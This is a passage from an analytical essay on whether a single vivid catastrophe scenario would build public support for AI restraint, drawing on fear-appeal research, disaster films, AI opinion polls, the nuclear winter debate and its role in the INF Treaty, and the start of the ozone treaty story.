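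A list can still backfire if its examples are weak. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people thought death from disease less likely when the description named unusual causes, such as cirrhosis, than when it just said "disease". Listing the paper clip factories beside engineered viruses might therefore make an AI disaster seem less likely. Who makes the list also matters. When Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall times they had been assertive, those asked for twelve examples rated themselves less assertive than those asked for six, apparently because finding twelve was hard. People who have to think up the routes to an AI disaster themselves could similarly find it hard and conclude that a disaster is unlikely.

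Vague warnings seem to be at a disadvantage. In a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people offered to pay an average of $14.12 for flight insurance that covered only terrorism, and $12.03 for insurance that covered death for any reason. The broader policy was worth more, but terrorism was easier to picture. Advocates of a single AI scenario could fairly cite this result against phrases such as "existential risk", but it doesn't show that one concrete danger would move people more than several.

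### What fear appeals achieve

A scenario can make a danger seem likelier without changing what people do. Psychologists have tested this mostly with "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals had a small but real effect, moving people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

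Messages with an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work, were associated with an effect about twice as large as messages without one (0.43 against 0.21). This is a problem for warnings about AI, because one voter can do very little about a frontier laboratory, let alone a foreign one. A nuclear freeze or a ban on spray cans gave people something definite to ask for, which a warning that AI could kill everyone doesn't do, however vivid it is.

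Highly frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that compared them (a difference of −0.05), though the estimate is imprecise. Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did change behaviour. So a scenario might influence people more by showing how the disaster would reach them than by raising the number of deaths.

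Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, although researchers had often predicted that they would. But for some topics, such as dental hygiene and driving safety, the average effects were small enough to be due to chance. Results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular campaign.

Most of this evidence comes from messages about personal health, and researchers usually measured the effect on the same day. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, with an average effect of 0.24. Getting a vaccination is very different from supporting a treaty that would take years to negotiate and might make the country lose its lead in a technology. Fear appeals also worked better for actions that people had to take only once, whereas political pressure on a government has to last.

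### Two disaster films

Films come closer to a canonical scenario than leaflets do, because millions of people see the same disaster at once. On 20 November 1983, more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After* on the ABC network, a drama about a nuclear war and its survivors in Kansas and Missouri. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear arsenals organised viewing parties, while conservatives accused ABC of spreading propaganda and panic.

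*The Day After* made people think about nuclear war, but it didn't obviously change what they wanted the government to do. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards (*Fallout From The Day After*, 1989). After the film, people had nuclear war on their minds more, thought they were less likely to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Steyaert (1985) had predicted the opposite, arguing that the film created fear without showing viewers how to remove the threat.

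Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it, which is plausible, but there was other frightening news in the same weeks. West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles two days after the broadcast, and the Soviet Union then walked out of arms talks in Geneva. A before-and-after survey cannot separate the film's effects from the effects of those events.

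Polls taken closer to the broadcast reduce that problem. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes nationwide telephone surveys run that evening, before and after the film. In a George Washington University poll, support for a nuclear freeze was the same after the broadcast as before. *Time* magazine reported another poll in which support for President Reagan's nuclear policies went up. Most Americans already favoured a freeze, which limited how much support could grow, but the film could have turned many people against Reagan's policies and apparently didn't.

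One reason may be that viewers who agreed about the disaster still disagreed about how to prevent it. A television news programme followed two families. The one that supported deterrence called the film propaganda, while the one that supported a freeze called it a slap in the face to the complacent. The Reagan administration said that the horror of nuclear war was why the country needed its weapons. Reagan himself later wrote that the film had depressed him, and a president's alarm may matter more than that of millions of viewers.

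*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which global warming abruptly brings on an ice age, had clearer effects, but on fewer people. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed 529 American adults after it opened, of whom 139 had seen it. About 83% of viewers were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers also rated several possible effects of warming as more likely and gave the issue a higher national priority. People who already worry about the climate are probably more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz adjusted for differences in background and politics, but such adjustments can't rule this out. Only about a tenth of American adults saw the film, so any effect on national opinion was slight.

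In a British study of the same film, Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed cinema audiences and reported in 2006 that it left viewers more worried about climate change and more motivated to act. But it also made them think that extreme events caused by climate change were less likely, and many had trouble separating the science from the fiction. Such confusion is a serious risk for AI, because the public saw rebellious machines in science fiction long before researchers warned about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot correct.

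### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

Neither film study assigned people at random to see the disaster. Ingram (2023) did so in an experiment on nuclear winter, *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, and asked about a specific decision. He recruited 3,000 people through the online survey company Prolific, half in Britain and half in the United States. A randomly chosen half of the participants first answered questions about nuclear winter and looked for a minute at two infographics estimating how many people would starve. All participants then read invented news reports in which Ukraine strikes deep into Russia and Russia responds by detonating three nuclear weapons over Ukraine. Finally, they rated possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

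Across the two countries, 315 of the 1,500 people who had not seen the infographics supported a nuclear strike (21%), compared with 266 of the 1,500 who had (18%). Ingram reports falls of 16% in the United States and 13% in Britain. These are correct as proportions of supporters but sound larger than a fall of three percentage points. He describes all the figures as statistically significant, but on a standard test the difference is significant only when the two countries are combined.

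Ingram emphasises that support fell by about a third among voters for the governing parties, from 24.6% to 15.8% among American Democrats and from 33.3% to 22.3% among British Conservatives. The numbers for Conservatives are small, with 38 supporters in one group and 27 in the other. In the United States, Democrats account for the whole decline. Among all other Americans, 62 people supported a strike without the infographics and 65 with them. A scenario can evidently change opinion in only one part of the public.

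The experiment is still the most direct evidence here that picturing a global catastrophe can make people more cautious about a policy that might cause it. One minute of information had a measurable effect, even on people who had just read about a nuclear attack. But without any reminder of nuclear winter, about four in five people still declined to support a nuclear strike, so most of the restraint came from something else. The experiment measured opinions straight after people saw the infographics, so we don't know how long the effect would have lasted.

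Ingram's results suggest that even a famous scenario can fade from public awareness. Only 7.5% of American respondents and 3.2% of British respondents said they had a good understanding of nuclear winter from recent media or culture. Slightly more, 9.1% and 5.4%, said they had a good understanding from memories of the 1980s.

### Experiments with AI warnings

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI warnings, three studies with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested a common criticism of existential-risk warnings, that they distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines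 made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry.

This weakens one form of the argument for a single scenario, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern and that each additional danger leaves less for the others. Among people who read headlines in a survey, concern about one danger didn't seem to reduce concern about others. Governments may be different, because officials have limited time and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

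Fully developed stories may spread people's attention over more dangers. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants read stories about AI in healthcare, others read and discussed such stories, and a control group did neither. The researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. The control group's answers clustered around a few, mainly worse health, loss of services and invasions of privacy. The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are divided more evenly among more types. It was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 among people who only read the stories and 3.70 among those who also discussed them. These values are equivalent to answers divided equally among about 5, 8 and 13 types of harm. The stories were about healthcare AI, not human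 extinction, but the result gives some reason to doubt that storytelling will bring the public to a single picture of catastrophe.

Some campaigners doubt that extinction is the right subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. In their tests, messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, did better. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work, but also a reason to want accurate results. The finding fits the fear-appeal research, in which personal risk mattered as well as severity.

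Coxon's posts received a burst of attention, which is different from the sustained pressure that Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for. The effect of public pressure also depends on what people demand. People angry about lost jobs may demand retraining or a tax on AI companies, neither of which would restrain frontier AI or require an agreement with China.

Hoes and Gilardi used headlines and measured concern. Their experiments show that people can worry about several AI dangers at once, but they don't show whether a single detailed scenario would win more support for international limits. A better test of the claim would randomly assign people to read about one concrete AI catastrophe, several of them, or a general warning, and then ask whether they would accept a costly treaty.

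### Concern without an agreed picture

The public is already worried about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from the same month by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Those who thought it was developing too quickly included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

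Question wording can change such figures a good deal, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people randomly and asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative views than positive. In the most lopsided result, from the Pew Research Center, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned.

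Americans became more concerned about AI without any one catastrophe scenario becoming widely accepted. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed close to that level. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People may have been reacting to the technology itself, to stories about jobs and cheating, or to the warnings that researchers issued in 2023. The survey question does not mention catastrophe, so the results don't show which of these people were reacting to.

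Americans differ on which AI danger worries them more, but they can support the same rule for different reasons. When Quinnipiac asked, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it, roughly what specialists call misuse and loss of control. Yet 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The remaining 14% is less than half the size of either group, so most people in both groups must have supported the standards.

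This is strong evidence against the idea that the public needs a canonical scenario to become concerned. A defender of the claim could reply that the concern is shallow. Almost half of the 73% were only "somewhat" concerned, and it is easy to tell a pollster that human extinction would be worrying. The poll also came within weeks of Coxon's warning, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. Part of the alarm may be temporary, though the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March.

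"Independent safety standards" is also an easy phrase to support. Someone who fears terrorists might want companies to restrict access to their models, while someone who fears runaway systems might want them to stop training more powerful ones. These two people could disagree once a government had to write the standards. A shared scenario might help then by showing what each standard is meant to prevent. The public is already somewhat divided on how far to go. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

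### From concern to votes and treaties

People can be very concerned about something and still vote on other issues, as they have with climate change. Leiserowitz found in his doctoral thesis, *Global Warming in the American Mind*, that Americans in both parties were concerned about global warming and inclined to support action, but that it was not a national priority and they had yet to confront the trade-offs. Global warming had a well-known mechanism and a fairly clear image by then, so a shared picture of a danger doesn't automatically make it a voting issue.

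AI became an election issue in 2026, mainly through its local and economic effects. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that data centers were prominent in major races before the midterm elections. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that a majority opposed building more of them. A data center is easy to picture and to oppose at a council meeting, so voters feel they can do something about it, which they don't feel when warned about extinction. But stopping one in Ohio would not limit what an AI company can build elsewhere.

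In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But the question concerned priorities within AI policy, so someone could give both answers and still vote on the cost of living. Voters who do care most about AI may not know which party to choose, since 39% of people trusted neither to handle it well. Concern also differs by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

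Support for international action is harder to measure, because most polls ask what the American government or American companies should do. One exception is *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), which surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters. It asked whether companies, governments or international institutions should manage 18 AI risks, from bias to human extinction. Both experts and voters preferred international institutions, which suggests that considering a variety of dangers does not by itself put people off international oversight. But 400 voters is a small sample, and respondents who chose international institutions might still oppose inspections by them.

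The hardest question for a treaty is whether people would still want restraint if it meant losing ground to a rival. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development but not China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to prioritise competing with China, while far more wanted it to keep AI under human control. But President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. On this evidence, the American public was more willing to slow down than its president, and a more vivid scenario would have had to persuade him as well as the public.

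## Nuclear winter and the arms reductions of the late 1980s

Nuclear winter is probably the closest thing to a canonical scenario that reached the leaders of two rival powers. It had a name and an image, it threatened whichever side started the war, and American and Soviet scientists endorsed it almost at once. Four years later, the two countries signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles. To judge whether the scenario helped bring about the treaty, we need to know who believed it, when, and what they did differently because of it.

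### How burning cities could cool the Earth

The cooling would come mainly from fires. A nuclear weapon that explodes above a city ignites buildings and fuel over a wide area. If the fires merge into a firestorm, the rising hot air can carry black soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight, while heat from the ground can still escape to space, so the surface cools. Crops then fail from cold and darkness, even in countries that took no part in the war.

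According to Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988), the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks came across the problem in 1982 while modelling what a nuclear war would do to the ozone layer. They found less ozone damage than people feared, because the superpowers had replaced their largest bombs with smaller ones. They then considered smoke, and quick calculations showed that it could block much of the sunlight and produce "twilight at noon".

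In *Nuclear winter*, published in *Science* on 23 December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan estimated how a nuclear war would affect temperatures. Their main case was a war of 5,000 megatons, equivalent to 5 billion tons of TNT or about 400,000 Hiroshima bombs. In many of their simulated wars of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust circled the Earth within one to two weeks. Average light levels fell to a few percent of normal, and temperatures on land could drop to between −15 and −25 °C.

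Turco, Toon and colleagues' most startling result was for a much smaller war. They estimated that 100 megatons, less than 1% of the explosive power in the superpowers' arsenals, could bring months of freezing temperatures to the Northern Hemisphere in summer. Martin points out that this scenario had 1,000 smaller bombs burning a vast number of cities, though many people took it to mean that 100 one-megaton bombs would be enough. A more realistic attack with the same total power would have set fire to far fewer cities and probably caused little cooling.

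### Sagan's campaign and the threshold

Sagan, an astronomer whose television series *Cosmos* had made him famous, told the public about nuclear winter before the paper came out. His article *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) appeared on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. More than 10 million Americans received it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Sagan pointed out that the world had fewer than 3,000 cities of 100,000 people or more, so the superpowers had far more weapons than deterrence could plausibly require.

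A two-day scientific conference opened in Washington the next day, with Soviet scientists joining by satellite. Knoblauch (2014), a historian of Cold War culture, writes that Sagan also campaigned by working with a public relations firm, preparing presentations for a college tour and appearing in ABC's televised discussion after *The Day After*. In that discussion, he compared the superpowers to two enemies in a room awash in gasoline, one holding 9,000 matches and the other 7,000.

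Sagan's longer article for policymakers, "Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1983), put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe very roughly between 500 and 2,000 strategic warheads, the kind that each superpower could deliver to the other's homeland. *Reason*'s "Nuclear Winter" (1985) reported the threshold more simply, as fewer than 1,000 weapons worldwide. The two countries had about 18,000 strategic warheads at the time, so they would have had to give up almost nine in ten to get below even the top of Sagan's range.

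Sagan's threshold was a number of warheads, which inspectors can count, and few catastrophe scenarios offer that. But his range extended 60% either side of its midpoint, whereas cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment collapsed when the range was only 7% either side. The comparison is loose, because people tolerate more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. The number of warheads was also a poor measure of the danger, since the amount of smoke depends on what burns. A thousand warheads aimed at city centres would produce far more soot than a thousand aimed at missile silos in open country.

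### What changed in Washington

The nuclear winter scenario reached the public too late to have started the American campaign against the arms race. The campaign for a nuclear freeze, a halt by both sides to building more weapons, was already winning local referendums in 1982. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, almost six months before the *Parade* article. Sagan may have helped to keep the campaign going, and Ingram's experiment shows that information about nuclear winter can shift opinion slightly. But the idea that the scenario created the public demand for arms control fails what Collier calls a hoop test.

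Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Defense Department to assess it. The department reported in 1985. An NBC broadcast that March, included by the documentary producer Retro Report, announced that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid. But this did not lead the Pentagon to want fewer weapons. According to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), the department argued that the possible climate effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that the United States should not relax its deterrent in the hope that fear of nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders.

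The Pentagon also doubted that Soviet leaders believed in the danger. In a report to Congress, it complained that Soviet scientists were repeating American analysis back to the Americans and that the Soviet Union was using the issue for propaganda. It concluded that the United States would probably never know for certain what Soviet leaders understood about the climatic effects, or how this would influence them in a crisis. So although scientists in both countries had publicly endorsed the scenario, the US government still did not regard it as common knowledge between the two countries. The report is strong evidence of the Pentagon's position because officials wrote it at the time, before there was a treaty to explain.

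President Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before its broadcast, and wrote in his diary that day that it had left him "greatly depressed". The entry is good evidence of how he felt. But he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. The entry also predates Sagan's article, so it is not evidence that nuclear winter influenced him.

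Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in an interview in February 1985, saying that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war would have no victor because it would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". This shows that he had heard of the theory and was willing to repeat it in public, but it doesn't prove that the theory changed his mind, because he had been saying since April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The historian Lawrence Badash, whose work Knoblauch summarises, argues that the administration even used nuclear winter to promote deterrence and Reagan's missile defence plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars".

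### Why both sides felt vindicated

Others besides the administration saw nuclear winter as support for their existing policies. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (1991), reviewed the strategic debate and found that both hawks and doves had responded ideologically. Hawks used nuclear winter to argue for limited nuclear strikes, modernised forces, weapons that would do less environmental damage, and missile defence. Doves used it to argue for arms control, disarmament or mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side is safe because neither could survive a war. Rueter and Kalil also identified a "pragmatic Center" that was more flexible.

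The hawks' arguments were self-serving but not unreasonable. If burning cities cause the cooling, small, accurate weapons aimed away from cities might avoid it. More fundamentally, the disaster would come from using the weapons, not from owning them. Sagan argued that a large first strike could be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, which later researchers called "self-assured destruction". A government could fully accept this and still conclude that it had no need to disarm, because nuclear war had become less likely. Nuclear winter gave governments a much clearer reason to avoid starting a war than to stop building missiles.

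Nuclear winter was therefore a danger to both sides, but it didn't give them a focal point for policy. Sagan proposed a threshold as that focal point, but many hawks accepted the mechanism and rejected the threshold.

### What reached Gorbachev

The theory is more likely to have influenced policy through the Soviet Union. The timing fits, since Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, after the theory had become public. The theory also had a direct way to reach him through the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who headed the Committee of Soviet Scientists, a group in the Soviet Academy of Sciences that worked on nuclear dangers with American colleagues. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, Sagan thanked Velikhov and other Soviet scientists for organising independent confirmations of the climatic effects. In *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers*, von Hippel (2013) recalls learning later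 that Velikhov had been in Gorbachev's circle of advisers all along.

Frank von Hippel, a physicist who met Gorbachev, worked with these scientists and knew them well, but he was writing about friends some thirty years later. Even in his account, nuclear winter plays a small part. Velikhov's group had first written to American scientists about missile defence. Von Hippel credits the group with specific, practical work, including persuading Gorbachev not to copy Reagan's missile defence programme, inviting American seismologists to monitor a Soviet test site, and demonstrating how to detect a warhead on a ship. They had access to Gorbachev and probably told him about nuclear winter, but that doesn't show that it changed his decisions.

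In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, Gorbachev recalled that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality", to act. He was in a position to know and had no need to mention the theory. But he was speaking thirteen years after the treaty and describing his own motives flatteringly. The interview is therefore what Collier calls "straw-in-the-wind" evidence, which supports a hypothesis without confirming it.

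Smithsonian magazine reports an earlier remark by Gorbachev, who told Reagan at a 1988 meeting that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. He said this closer to the events but still after the treaty, and he may have praised a famous American to an American president partly out of courtesy.

Gorbachev gave a different motive in February 1987, when he told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body, that the Soviet Union should offer a separate deal on medium-range missiles. He called the offer "our response to the state of public opinion around the world", according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, the best contemporary record of Gorbachev's reasoning. Fear of nuclear winter may have contributed to that opinion, but Gorbachev was talking about the political benefits of the offer, not the climate.

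Some Soviet citizens also used the theory of nuclear winter to criticise their own government. Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group, a small independent peace movement, held demonstrations to publicise it, and the authorities tried and imprisoned Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism". Knoblauch quotes the historian Paul Rubinson's finding that officials grew alarmed when dissidents turned the theory against Soviet policies. This is the clearest sign that the theory worried the Soviet state, but the state did not respond by disarming.

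### How historians judge its influence

Rubinson (2014) argues in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* that historians are wrong to have "largely dismissed" nuclear winter as a political movement. In his view, it influenced the American debate about nuclear weapons and resonated in the Soviet Union. Knoblauch agrees in a review that the Soviet side is important, and reports Rubinson's conclusion that Congress largely ignored the theory while some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, paid attention to it. Badash concluded in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* that the theory was plausible but did little to shape policy.

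Rubinson and Badash disagree less than they appear to. Rubinson writes mainly about debate, dissent and scientists' ability to challenge their governments, while Badash writes about what those governments did. A theory can have plenty of influence on debate and dissent but hardly any on policy. Badash's verdict on policy fits the American evidence better. Rubinson has a good case for adding nuclear winter to the long list of things that may have encouraged Gorbachev, but not for putting it near the top.

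### Why the missiles went

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated more than 2,600 American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The dispute behind it began several years before scientists proposed the idea of nuclear winter. The Soviet Union had begun deploying SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe in the 1970s. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles there from 1983 unless negotiations removed the need for them. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles.

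The treaty was on the agenda, and its central idea had been proposed, two years before the theory of nuclear winter appeared. This timing matters because Levy and colleagues found that new ideas have the most influence while an issue is getting onto the agenda. The theory also had no obvious effect on the talks when it appeared. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, about three weeks after Soviet scientists had endorsed the theory over a satellite link.

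Public protest explains much of the American side. In Boston Review, the historian Lawrence Wittner argues from interviews with former Reagan officials that they took the freeze movement and the huge demonstrations in Western Europe very seriously. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled running a campaign that sent officials across the country to argue against the freeze. Reagan later wrote that the zero option came from "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". The night it was announced, Richard Burt of the State Department joked to a European campaigner that the Americans had got the idea from the protesters' banners.

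Protest also made the offer hard to withdraw. Some officials had supported the zero option because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it. When Gorbachev accepted the principle, Secretary of State George Shultz thought backing out would be "political dynamite". Wittner relies heavily on recollections and is arguing against people who give all the credit to Reagan's military build-up. Still, the Politburo notes support him. His detailed account of the treaty does not mention nuclear winter.

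The build-up probably mattered more than Wittner allows. Before 1983 the United States was offering not to deploy missiles that it had not yet built. Once the missiles were in West Germany, the Soviet Union could remove a real threat by giving up its own. Soviet leaders could have found this a better bargain even if, as former leaders have said, American military strength did not overawe them.

Economic strain gave Soviet leaders a reason to reduce their military burden, and Knoblauch suggests that nuclear winter may have given Gorbachev a further justification. But neither can explain the timing of the arms reductions by itself. The Soviet economy was also in trouble under Gorbachev's predecessors, who had walked out of the talks, and Soviet scientists had endorsed the theory of nuclear winter sixteen months before he took power.

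The main change was Gorbachev's leadership. Von Hippel says that Gorbachev and his liberal advisers wanted to end the arms race. Gorbachev's actions fit this, since he stopped nuclear tests in July 1985 and in January 1986 proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The remaining obstacle was that he insisted any deal on missiles also restrict missile defence. He dropped this condition in February 1987, after an adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, urged him to separate the two issues and the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that Reagan's missile defence programme would fail on its own. By then Congress had also limited the programme to research and development.

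The arms treaties suggest that nuclear winter was not driving policy, since neither aimed to bring arsenals down to Sagan's threshold for it. The INF Treaty left the superpowers' strategic arsenals untouched. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut deployed strategic warheads by about half. Halving the 18,000 warheads that Sagan had counted would leave 9,000, more than four times the top of his range for the threshold. Negotiators may have hoped to make deeper cuts later.

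Given Gorbachev, the missile dispute and the protests, the INF Treaty would probably have happened without the theory of nuclear winter. The theory may have strengthened Gorbachev's determination, and perhaps Reagan's, but both men had other reasons for wanting an agreement.

 

### From nuclear winter to "nuclear autumn"

The forecast itself became milder during the same years. The 1983 model was one-dimensional. It calculated temperatures at different heights but not from place to place, so it could not show how winds would carry warmth from the oceans to the land. The 1983 paper acknowledged that the oceans would moderate the cooling, but Martin notes that most readers focused on the extreme figures for land. Climate scientists who used three-dimensional models found less cooling. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had done important early work on the subject, decided that "nuclear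 autumn" was a better description.

By 1990 the original group had revised its figures too. *Climate and Smoke*, by Turco, Toon and colleagues, reported that the most likely amounts of soot from a full-scale war would lower midsummer land temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20 °C. A place where July is normally 20 °C would fall to between 0 and 10 °C, which is much less extreme than −25 °C but would still ruin a harvest. Thompson rejected the idea that humanity might die out, but he did not dispute that the climate would suffer badly.

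The public seems to have missed this distinction. Von Hippel told Retro Report that many people concluded that the concern was exaggerated and that they could stop worrying. Sagan damaged the theory's reputation further in 1991 by warning that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could disrupt harvests in Asia, which it didn't. An ordinary scientific revision looked like a retreat because Sagan and his colleagues had publicised the most frightening version so widely.

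Scouras and colleagues think official interest in nuclear winter faded mainly because the Cold War ended, although the impractical policy proposals, the mixture of science and politics, and the unresolved uncertainties also contributed. In a comparison with climate change, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2023) points out that the uncertainties gave governments a convenient reason to do nothing.

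### Where the science stands

Research revived in 2007, when scientists began to model a smaller war between India and Pakistan. Most of the new studies predicted global effects, but one from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found negligible effects on the climate. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that institutional interests have shaped the doubts, but accepts that many of the uncertainties are real.

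Most of the disagreement is about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. According to Ross, the studies largely agree that a large amount there would cause substantial global cooling. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review that Congress requested, similarly describes scientists' ability to simulate the climate as fairly robust, but reports much greater uncertainty about which targets a war would hit, how modern cities would burn, and how societies would respond.

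The committee proposed four wars for future researchers to model, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the wars' outcomes, so its report neither confirms nor refutes nuclear winter. Toon, one of the original five, was still working through the same chain of uncertainties in CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026). According to the lecture's announcement, estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth.

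*Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, published in Physics Today, considered a cut to about 6% of the 70,000 warheads that existed in 1986 and warned against assuming that the environmental danger would shrink in proportion.

The United Nations is now trying to establish an account that more governments will accept. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the UN last studied in 1988. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel's 21 experts will examine effects ranging from climate to public health and report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia voted against creating it. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* takes such opposition as a sign that these governments know how devastating their weapons are and want to keep the public from finding out. They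 may have had other objections, but more than forty years after Sagan's article, the nuclear powers still disagreed about whether to study the scenario together.

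## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone treaty looks like a better case for the claim than the missile treaty does. Scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, and 28 months later governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). But governments had set a target date for a binding treaty before they knew about the hole, and they signed the treaty before scientists had established what caused it. This timing makes it hard to accept, as it stands, the usual account in IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* that the discovery spurred governments to move from a weak convention to binding controls.

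### From spray cans to the Vienna Convention

Ozone, a form of oxygen, is thinly spread high in the atmosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then break down another ozone molecule.

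Americans acted on this prediction long before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. A 1971 estimate had already linked each 1% of ozone lost to 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The market for CFC sprays collapsed before any regulation, according to Richard Benedick, later the chief American negotiator. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in non-essential sprays, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%. Canada and Sweden introduced similar bans.

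Most European governments remained unconvinced. Their voters took little interest, and chemical companies such as Britain's ICI warned that controls would be expensive and lead to job losses. These governments settled for voluntary codes, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. When American officials argued in 1985 that the ozone layer might suddenly collapse, European leaders accused them of "scare-mongering". The danger had a clear mechanism and a frightening consequence, but for a decade it led only to national bans, in countries where people could easily give up spray cans.

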